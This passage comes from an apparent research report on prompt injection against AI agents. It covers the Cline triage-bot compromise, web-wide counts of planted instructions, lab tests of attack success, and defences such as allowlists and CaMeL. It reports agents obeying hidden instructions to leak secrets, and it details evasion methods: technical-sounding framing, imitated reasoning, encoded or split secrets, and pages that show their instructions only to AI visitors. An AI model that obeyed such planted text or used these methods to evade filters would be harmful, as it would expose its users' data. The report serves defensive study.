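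The anonymous email is good evidence that its sender had Cline's npm credential. The sender claimed to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials that still worked. Cline believed that it had revoked both the day before, but the release a week later proved that the npm credential still worked. Someone without that credential could only have guessed this. The sender was apparently mistaken or bluffing about OpenVSX, because Rizwan says that Cline had replaced that credential successfully.

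No one has published a log of Cline's bot running the planted command or a record of the credential leaving the nightly workflow. Bargury could not recover the code the installation script was meant to fetch. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw but does not say that anyone did it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the injection.

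Bargury goes further and states with high confidence that whoever opened the issue also published the release. But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log of his investigation from the day before, still lists this as an open question and says a third person might have obtained the stolen credential. His report does not explain how he settled it. He did much of the work with Raptor, a security tool built on Anthropic's coding agent, and the report contradicts itself about whether he recovered one of the deleted scripts. The archived issue is stronger evidence because others can look it up.

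Most likely, someone stole the credential in late January or early February by injecting instructions into the triage bot, and that person or an associate used it on 17 February. The credential could have leaked another way, but no published evidence suggests it did.

### What the case is evidence for

If this account is right, an indirect prompt injection led to altered software on users' computers. If the credential leaked some other way, the release resulted from ordinary credential theft, and the bot's flaw played no part in it. In either case, an outsider planted instructions for an AI agent on a live project before the flaw was public, and both Khan's tests and Cline's account indicate that the attack could have worked.

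In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that also began with a GitHub issue. The company planted instructions in an issue on a public project. When the project's owner asked an AI agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the owner's private projects and published information from them in the public one. Invariant Labs had arranged the test itself, so no outsider lost data. Unlike this earlier research, the Cline attack involved someone else's project, and users downloaded the tampered release thousands of times.

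The Cline attack also required less of the agent. In the Invariant Labs attack, the agent had to find private data and write it somewhere public, which gave the model several chances to refuse. Cline's bot only had to run one installation command, after which conventional malicious code could carry out the remaining steps.

The case is weaker evidence of what criminals want from such attacks. Bargury thinks the person behind the account hunts for bugs to earn rewards. The day before the Cline issue, the same account targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. That attack involved no AI. It hid commands in the name of a branch, which a script then passed to a shell. The person may have seen a language model that read issue titles as another program that failed to separate data from commands.

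### Where ordinary controls would have stopped it

Cline could have stopped the attack by restricting the triage bot's tools, without making the model better at resisting injection. Triage requires reading an issue and perhaps labelling or answering it, so Khan recommends limiting such a bot to reading files and running a few GitHub commands. A malicious issue title could still make the bot write a foolish reply, but not install a package. Cline removed the bot and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

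Keeping the cache out of the nightly release would have contained an attacker who already controlled the bot, though each nightly build would have taken a few minutes longer. Cline has now stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan also suggests publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, so that an attacker who broke into the nightly build could tamper only with the test versions.

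Short-lived credentials would have helped because there was a delay between the theft and the release. With trusted publishing, GitHub confirms the identity of the running workflow and npm gives it a credential that soon expires. Plate and Likhith found that Cline already published this way but had left the older method enabled, so a long-lived credential still worked. npm advises projects to restrict the older method once they have set up trusted publishing, and Cline has since done so. Trusted publishing would not have made up for the shared cache, though, because an attacker whose code was running inside the nightly workflow might have obtained a fresh credential there and published the same night.

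Even after the theft, complete revocation would have prevented the release. On 9 February Cline deleted the wrong npm credential, then checked a management page that showed no active credentials but did not list the exposed one. Trying to use the exposed credential would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now tests old credentials this way. Cline also missed a warning when Khan passed on the anonymous email, replying that everything had been revoked.

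The simplest remedy would have been to respond to Khan when he reported the flaw on 1 January. The planted issue did not appear until 28 January. Cline removed the bot within half an hour once the flaw was public, so it could have closed this route weeks before anyone is known to have tried it. Cline told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

Users had some protection. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged version 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after it appeared, because a user account, rather than the usual workflow, had published it and it lacked the signed record that links a package to its source code. Plate suggests that users look for such records before installing, but concedes that this is practical only for packages they choose themselves, not for the hundreds or thousands of others those packages bring in. Likhith recommends waiting two days before adopting any new version, and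 StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces this delay. Users who waited would have avoided the altered release, which was current for only eight hours, but they would also receive urgent security fixes two days late.

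## How often attackers plant instructions for AI systems

The Cline case involved a planted instruction on a single project. Several groups have tried to measure how common such instructions are, mostly by searching public web pages. Their counts of attempts do not show how often AI systems obeyed.

### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The archive holds mostly static pages, such as blogs and forums, including their comments. It excludes pages behind a login and sites that opt out of crawling, so it misses most social media.

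Google first searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the surrounding page. Human reviewers checked the results.

Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as an invisible line telling an AI to change its tone. Some site owners used injections to try to add context to AI summaries of their pages, which Google considers benign. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors, and one of these injections seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other sites tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by directing them to a page that never finishes loading.

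Google classed an injection as malicious if it was meant to steal or destroy data. Google found only a few attempts at theft, and they were crude. The example it shows of these is a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. The destructive injections included commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

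Google repeated the search on several monthly copies of the archive and found 32% more in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Malicious text on web pages increased, but the number of attackers or thefts may not have. Google did not publish the counts behind the percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not say whether it counted pages, websites or distinct texts. The difference matters because a site owner can put one line on hundreds of pages by adding it to a template.

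### The absolute numbers

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 crawl, an earlier copy of the same archive, for 3,963 phrases. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). After checking the matches, partly by hand, they were left with 12,075 injections on 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

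They found more through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. The table shows what these injections were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
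| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only four of the thirteen attempted thefts asked for secrets, while the other nine asked the model to reveal its developer's instructions. Another 157 injections, which the table includes under disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database. The attempted thefts and commands roughly correspond to Google's malicious category and total at most 170. Google's 32% rise would add about 54 to that total. Google searched more pages, so it may have started with a larger number, but its percentage could easily describe a small increase in the number of injections.

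Counts of injections also exaggerate how many people write them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, and one host had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send users to a particular website. In the Common Crawl data, about 81% of injections came from the site's own operator. Only 220 were in comments and other user-submitted material, where an outsider could plant text on someone else's site.

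Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. This does not show whether the total was growing, because the researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and so missed injections that had disappeared by then.

### Pranks, puzzles and fraud on live pages

Security companies have published individual examples, which show more about attackers' motives. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani describes ten live pages that the company found by searching for four common phrases. He classes them as attempts at fraud, data destruction, theft of API keys and other attacks. He does not say how many pages Forcepoint searched or report that any AI system followed the instructions.

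Some of the ten look less hostile than he suggests. One page has instructions for AI assistants to provide a secret API key but not to "spit out the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is hidden text that players try to find, so this may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people solving it with AI. Another page has instructions for the AI to refuse questions on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn. A third page looks more like fraud, since it has step-by-step instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal.

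Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools, but identical text can also spread among website owners who copy each other to protect their own work. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, proposed ending each of his blog posts with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" a hundred thousand times, to make copying his writing expensive for AI companies. Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well* describes how a second site owner built on the idea and a third then adopted it.

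*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides better evidence of criminal intent. The team found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to make an AI ad-review system approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a real ad-review system. It rates the severity of injections by what their authors wanted, because defenders can seldom tell which ones succeed. It therefore rates a hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database as "critical" even if no AI system ever reads it.

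Press reports sometimes overstated the evidence. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cited Google and Forcepoint as reporting attacks "executed against production AI systems". Both companies had found hostile instructions on web pages, but neither had shown a deployed system following them.

Searches of this kind also miss instructions that attackers word carefully. A search for familiar phrases would probably not have found the EchoLeak email, which Aim Labs worded as if for a human reader. Khodayari and colleagues note that their search could miss instructions that are in other languages, disguised or inside images, so their count is a minimum.

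A website can also show different text to different visitors. Willison described a demonstration in July 2026 in which researchers' web page showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's assistant, Claude, so an archive's crawler would have received a harmless page. The attack extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the route it used.

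### Decoy servers and criminal tools

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026), by the security company Wiz, describes attacks on decoy servers, which look real but exist to record what attackers do. The decoys ran AI software, including LangChain and Flowise, two tools for building agents. Wiz reports that attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that looked up an internet address they controlled, so they would know it had run even if the agent's reply revealed nothing. The attackers then fetched further code, and successful sessions ended with a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

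These attackers sent their prompts straight to the agent, so their direct injections provide little evidence of how often people plant instructions in emails or web pages. Wiz saw which commands ran but did not capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely wording from published attacks. On other decoys, intruders ran commands through ordinary software flaws, so the commands alone don't prove that a model followed a prompt. Wiz does not say how many attempts it recorded.

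Still, decoys can show what attackers do after they get in, which a search of web pages cannot. In these sessions, attackers used the machine's computing power, though a decoy may have few documents worth stealing. A decoy like this also has no employee who asks an assistant to summarise their email, so it could not record an attack like EchoLeak.

Also in August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Google had expected attacks to grow as agents became more valuable targets and automation made attacks cheaper. If criminals now have such tools, attacks may already be more sophisticated than the simple ones Google saw in February. However, the development of these tools does not show that criminals have stolen anything with them.

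### Planted text must first reach the model

Planted text does nothing until an AI system reads it. Ruth's assistant read all her new mail and Cline's bot read the title of every new issue, so an attacker only had to deliver the text. An assistant that searches a large collection reads only the few passages that best match the user's question, which is why the EchoLeak email covered many subjects.

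In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to get a document with planted instructions into search results. They used eleven public document collections on subjects such as medicine and finance, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one document with planted instructions and checked whether it appeared in the first five search results.

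A document that contained only the instructions never appeared in the results. When the researchers optimised the document for the question, it appeared nearly every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the two hardest ones. The optimisation cost about 21 cents per question with an OpenAI embedding model. The size of the collection made no clear difference to how often the attack worked, but the attack was harder when the collection already held several documents that closely matched the question.

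Chang and colleagues also tested complete attacks on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, using ten questions its owner might ask. One planted email contained instructions for the AI system to run a program to send out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. The attack worked on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in up to 80% of trials when several agents shared the task, but in only 2% to 4% when one agent did everything. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted another agent's request without seeing the planted email.

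These results depend on the attacker knowing roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the search uses. A document optimised for one small open model appeared in only 10% of searches that used OpenAI's model. The researchers did not test systems that re-rank their search results or combine embedding-based search with other methods, and those systems may be harder to attack.

Most of the planted text found in the web searches would therefore probably never reach an assistant that has to pick it out of a large collection. An agent that opens the page for another reason would still read it. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 highest-ranked domains, so agents should encounter such text less often on popular sites.

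### Failed attempts or unnoticed thefts

The lack of known victims could mean that planted instructions rarely work, or that nobody notices when they do. On the public web, the evidence favours the first explanation. Few of the texts try to steal anything, and most of those that do are crude. When Khodayari and colleagues gave pages with such texts directly to models to summarise, even the smallest models obeyed at most 8% of the time.

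But a thief who wanted one firm's salary file would have little reason to put instructions on a public website and wait. Emailing them to the firm would be more direct, and none of these studies searched mailboxes, shared drives or workplace chats. The firm's own records might not reveal the theft either, because they would show only routine actions by Ruth's assistant. An investigator could not tell why the assistant took those actions unless the software also kept the text that the model had read.

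The planted issue in the Cline case became known because someone published altered software and a public archive had kept the issue's title. A thief who copied data from a private mailbox might leave no such evidence, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence that thefts of private data are rare.

AI suppliers are best placed to measure how often attackers plant instructions because they can see both what the model reads and what it does next. A supplier could search sessions for cases where outside text contained instructions and the model then sent private data somewhere the user had not requested. It would need to publish the number of sessions searched as well as the number of thefts found. It should also plant test injections and report how many the search caught, since a low count might otherwise mean only that the search missed attacks. Customers might reasonably object to a supplier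 reading their prompts.

Anyone scanning the web for planted instructions could request each page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of an AI assistant. Comparing the copies would reveal instructions served only to AI systems. If they also published monthly totals of affected pages and hosts alongside any percentage, readers could tell whether the threat was growing from a handful of cases or from thousands.

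Organisations could also plant canary credentials, which are fake credentials that trigger an alert when someone tries to use them. To test whether thieves find them through its AI assistant, an organisation could put some in files the assistant can open and others in similar files it cannot. If thieves repeatedly used only the ones the assistant could open, that would be strong evidence of theft through the assistant. If many organisations did this for a long time and nobody used any of the canaries, that would suggest such thefts are rare.

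## Tests of whether models and system designs resist injected instructions

Researchers can measure how often models follow injected instructions by planting some where an agent that handles only fake data will read them. Attack success rates in such tests range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording of the attack, the number of attempts and the software around the model.

### Why models obey

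Ye and colleagues examined whether models track the source of the text they process. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for different roles, such as user and tool result, and recorded the numbers a model computed internally while processing them. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from those numbers. Because the passages were the same for each role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

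They then applied the probe to 200 real conversations with the users' messages marked as tool results. Across four models, the probe gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from a user and at most 20% of being a tool result. Writing style affected the models' internal numbers far more than the marker did, so a model may process a command that sounds like a user's as if the user had typed it.

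The probe also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues paired one command to send out a file with 212 introductions, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. They hid the resulting texts in web pages that an agent had to summarise. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The introductions may have differed in other ways that affected the agent's behaviour, but the pattern held even among those that made the same claim about the speaker.

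Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and attackers can imitate this reasoning too. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command in a web page, most models sent out a file of secrets in 0% to 2% of runs. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a related test, where a user typed harmful requests, the researchers rewrote the imitation to make the same argument in a different style, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones. The models in these tests dated from 2025 and included GPT-5, but the researchers used the probe on only four medium-sized models.

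In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied how the apparent purpose of an instruction affects whether a model obeys it. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a fake secret, which it was allowed to send only to one trusted address. Its tools recorded each request without sending anything. The researchers ran each test on a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one.

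GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 runs with ten kinds of openly worded instructions. Rahman and Kim then asked for the same leak in seven other ways, mostly by presenting it as a routine technical step or making the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. Two versions succeeded in all 20 runs, three succeeded in some, and two never succeeded.

Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers paraphrased one of the most successful versions five times, and the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. But thirteen attacks that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 runs, so a technical-sounding request is not enough.

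The agent's confidentiality rule made little difference. When Rahman and Kim removed it, the attack success rate rose from 32% to 38%, a smaller gap than between two runs of the same test. They concluded that GPT-4o had treated the leak as part of its task and so never applied the rule. A broader rule against sending the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts. When they removed that phrase and kept only a list of forbidden behaviours, 49% of attempts succeeded.

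All six models that Rahman and Kim tested date from 2024 or earlier, and four are small enough to run on a personal computer. Rewording made attacks succeed far more often on five of the six. However, all 48 attempts against the ChatGPT product failed, and Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a different model, a filter or stricter instructions had stopped the attacks. The 100% figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

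The two studies may describe different mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' account, the model misidentifies who is speaking. Rahman and Kim's attacks might work even on a model that correctly identifies the text as coming from a web page, because pages often contain legitimate instructions for completing a task, such as which fields of a form to fill in. Rahman and Kim did not examine the model's internal numbers, so their results do not show whether the mistakes differ. If they are right, though, better tracking of roles would not stop every attack.

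### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that such tests are misleading because a real attacker can change the attack after seeing it fail. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks.

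The researchers used automated attacks in which a program proposed some text, observed how the defended system responded, revised the text and tried again. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

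| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to give it more attention | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
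| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all in the same way. They also gave attackers plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, a score showing how suspicious each attempt had looked. A stranger who emails Ruth would not get that score, but could practise on their own account with the same assistant. The people in the contest also had only limited feedback, yet they succeeded in every scenario. When the researchers compared people with the automated search on a selection of scenarios, people collectively succeeded in all of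 them and the search succeeded in 69%.

### Training the model and screening its input

Suppliers can train a model on examples of planted instructions, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. But the model may learn to resist only attacks like those examples. On a fixed test, 2% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, but Nasr and colleagues later raised the success rate to 96%.

Rahman and Kim found something similar when they tested SecAlign, an earlier version of this kind of training, on a small Llama model. Without SecAlign, the model obeyed a standard injection in all 20 runs. SecAlign blocked that injection in all 20 runs, but reworded attacks still succeeded 32.5% of the time. The test was hard for SecAlign because its developers had trained it for text tasks, not for agents with tools.

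Nasr and colleagues note that training image-recognition systems on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Training that continually searched for new attacks did protect them, but only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI now does something closer to this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, which means failures fell by a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for this test, so tests by outsiders are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

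Training can also make a model less useful. Ye and colleagues warn that a model that learns to distrust every request to upload a file may refuse even when its user wants one uploaded.

A classifier that screens text before the model reads it is easier to add, because the supplier does not need to change the model. But Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak by wording its instructions as if they were meant for a person, and Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks often looked like ordinary office notes. A stricter classifier would catch more of these attacks but also block more genuine notes.

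Rahman and Kim had better results when they used GPT-4o-mini only as a detector. They asked it whether each page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. This is probably a best-case result, since the researchers told the model exactly what to look for and did not try to disguise the attacks from it. The same model leaked the secret in most of the reworded attacks when it was summarising the page, so a separate check can catch injected instructions that a model misses during another task.

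Safeguards around the model have also reduced attack success rates in suppliers' own tests. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported that improved safeguards cut the share of an adaptive attacker's attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% on coding tasks. Despite these large reductions, an attacker can still get through by making more attempts.

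### Separating the user's instructions from outside text

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models and a conventional program, and does not require a model to recognise attacks. Suppose Ruth asks it to send Amir, a client, the drawing he requested in his latest email.

1. A planning model sees Ruth's request but none of her mail. It writes a short program with steps to find Amir's latest email, get the name of the drawing from it, fetch that file and send it to Amir.
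2. An interpreter, which is conventional software without a language model, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside the firm.
3. A reading model receives the email and returns the name of the drawing. It has no tools, so if the email contains a hidden order to send the salary file to a stranger, the reading model cannot carry it out. The planning model never sees the order.
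4. The interpreter fetches the named file. It keeps a record of who may see the file and of the fact that an outsider's email determined which file to fetch.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks those records against the firm's rules. If hidden text had made the reading model return the name of the salary file, the interpreter would find that Amir may not see it, and would stop or ask Ruth.

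The protection depends on the interpreter and the firm's rules. If the firm's records wrongly allowed Amir to see the salary file, the last check would let the file through. Hidden text could also make the reading model name the wrong drawing, and Amir would receive that drawing if he was allowed to see it.

Rahman and Kim tested a simpler version without the interpreter's records. Their planning model did not receive the web page, and the model that read the page did not receive the secret. Reworded attacks failed in all 80 runs. For openly worded attacks, one passage of the paper reports no leaks in 100 runs, while another reports one leak. Either result follows largely from the design, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge, because a model cannot leak a secret it does not have.

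The simpler version produced a useful summary for nine out of ten clean pages. Summaries suit this design because the planning model can decide the steps without knowing what the page contains. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL lost substantially more usefulness on tasks where the steps depend on the content. If Ruth asked the assistant to deal with whatever Amir wanted, the planning model would have to read his email before it could write a program, and instructions hidden in the email could then affect the plan.

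According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which controls how information may flow through an agent and aims to block indirect injection with fixed rules.

### Limiting what an agent may combine

A developer who cannot rebuild an agent can still follow Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three risky properties in a session. Following the rule often means splitting a job into separate sessions. For example, one session could read a supplier's website without access to Ruth's files, and another could search her files without access to outside text or the web.

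The rule does not require the model to resist injected instructions, but the sessions must be separate in practice. If Ruth's web session could write to a memory that her file session reads, planted text could pass from one to the other, as it did between Copilot conversations in CoSnitch. The developer would have to discard any notes the web session saved or treat them as untrusted. An organisation can apply the same reasoning when deciding which accounts employees may connect to an AI tool.

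A person can also approve the risky step, which lets the agent have all three properties, but this helps only if the person can judge the request. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Egress* that users usually cannot tell whether a web request described as a connection check is genuine.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

Lan and colleagues studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. They planted instructions in a page's title, description, text or links and asked an agent to summarise the page. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and had a fake secret in its input.

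The agent sent data to the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal because the agent had already sent the secret in a web request. A safety check that examines only the final answer would miss almost all of these leaks. The success rate was high because the test was easy for the attacker, with few instructions given to the agent and the secret placed in its input.

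The researchers then compared defences, with 30 runs each, against an attack that always worked without them. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the attack's success rate to 67%. Putting markers around outside text made no difference by itself, but combining it with that instruction reduced the rate to 57%. An allowlist, which permits requests only to approved domains, stopped every leak, even though the agent attempted one in every run.

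This is strong evidence for allowlists when the attacker's server is clearly not on the list. An attacker may get around an allowlist through a service that forwards data, as Microsoft services did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests to any other site, so it suits an invoice-processing agent better than one that does research on the open web.

A filter can instead check outgoing data for secrets, but it has to recognise them. Rahman and Kim's first filter looked for the exact secret, and it lowered the attack success rate only from 57% to 50% because attackers could have GPT-4o write the secret backwards or in another encoding. Rahman and Kim then made the filter decode the encodings they had thought of, which stopped all of those attacks. A simple letter-substitution code they had left out still got past the filter in all 20 runs.

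Lan and colleagues avoided detection another way, by having the agent split the secret into four parts and send each separately. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%, although the attack as a whole also failed more often. They report that a filter for random-looking text prevented every leak, but this result is hard to interpret. The filter blocks requests that score at least 4.0 on its measure of randomness, and the example key in their paper scores only about 3.8. The agent also made no attempts to send data in those runs, and the paper does not explain how the agent could have known about the filter.

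For agents that must be able to contact any site, Rahman and Kim suggest tracking the secret from the moment it enters the system and refusing to send anything derived from it. This would work however the secret was encoded. CaMeL's interpreter does this kind of tracking, but a customer usually cannot add it to a finished product.

### Success rates for recent models

Suppliers now publish results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests to attack AI agents. The benchmark measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts, averaged over many scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. The Astra system card gives OpenAI's results.

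| Model | Publisher of the result | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% |

Both companies' newer models did much better than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one company's results and 27.0% in the other's, so the companies evidently used different attacks or settings, and Opus 5's 2.0% should not be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026. The contestants could not have adapted their attacks to Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so Nasr and colleagues' criticism of fixed tests partly applies.

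Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Attackers may also find methods that the testers did not try.

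### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An injection attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once over many. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Real attack attempts are seldom independent. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. The rates were lower probably because the average combines easy and hard scenarios. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, while further attempts at the hard ones mostly fail.

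Treating attempts as independent can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Rahman and Kim's five paraphrases had an average success rate of 52%, so at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. The attacker's actual chance was 96%, because they would try three different paraphrases instead of repeating one that had failed. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better still, but a defender who noticed the failures might block the sender before the next attempt.

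Even with a low success rate, an attacker with many targets can expect some successes without trying any target twice. If someone sent one email to each of 10,000 assistants and the success rate were 0.2%, the average number of successes would be 20. That average would be the same if all the assistants ran the same product, but the email might then succeed against a large share of them or against none. This estimate assumes that every assistant reads the email and that the attack is as effective as those in the benchmark.

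Anthropic does not treat a low attack success rate as safe. According to PYMNTS, a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker still represents "meaningful risk". When discussing Opus 4.5 in an article on browser use, Anthropic wrote that prompt injection was far from solved.

### Whether the flaw can be removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025, in a post by David C, that prompt injection may never be fully removed from language models. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Test results have improved greatly since then, but they do not refute this view. A test can show only that the attacks it included failed, which is a weaker assurance than parameterised queries give against SQL injection.

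The strongest reply is that a system can be secure even if its model is not. An allowlist or a design such as CaMeL can guarantee that certain actions never happen, if the software works correctly and its rules are right. This is compatible with the centre's position, since David C also recommends controls outside the model. Nasr and colleagues' results do not count against such designs, because all twelve defences they broke relied on a model to resist or detect the attack.

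The guarantees cover only what the rules describe. They can ensure that the salary file does not reach a stranger, but not that Ruth's summary of an email is accurate. The rules also limit an agent most where it would save the most work. Ruth's morning summary needs no web access, and the software can set its steps before opening any mail, so she would lose little. An assistant that handles customers' requests has to read each one before it can choose its steps. Its developer can restrict it to a few safe actions, have a person approve the others, or accept some risk that a customer's message will misdirect it.

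## An experiment that tracked secrets placed in AI prompts

Any company that handles a prompt can leak it, even without injected instructions. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers, then watched for anyone using the secrets. HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, led the work. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, which quotes Dragos's post, strangers used some of the secrets to try to get into Dragos's test systems.

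### The path of a prompt

Suppose Ruth pastes a contract into a drafting tool and asks for a summary. The company that makes the tool doesn't run its own language model, so the contract may pass through several other places.

1. **The application.** The drafting tool adds its own instructions to the contract and sends everything on. Its maker can read the text and may keep a copy so that Ruth can return to the conversation.
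2. **The gateway.** An AI gateway, such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter, passes requests to many model providers and holds the credentials for all of them. Whoever runs it can read the requests. Ramp's *Router*, for example, records inputs and outputs by default and keeps them for a year. A customer can turn this off, but that does not delete what Ramp has already stored.
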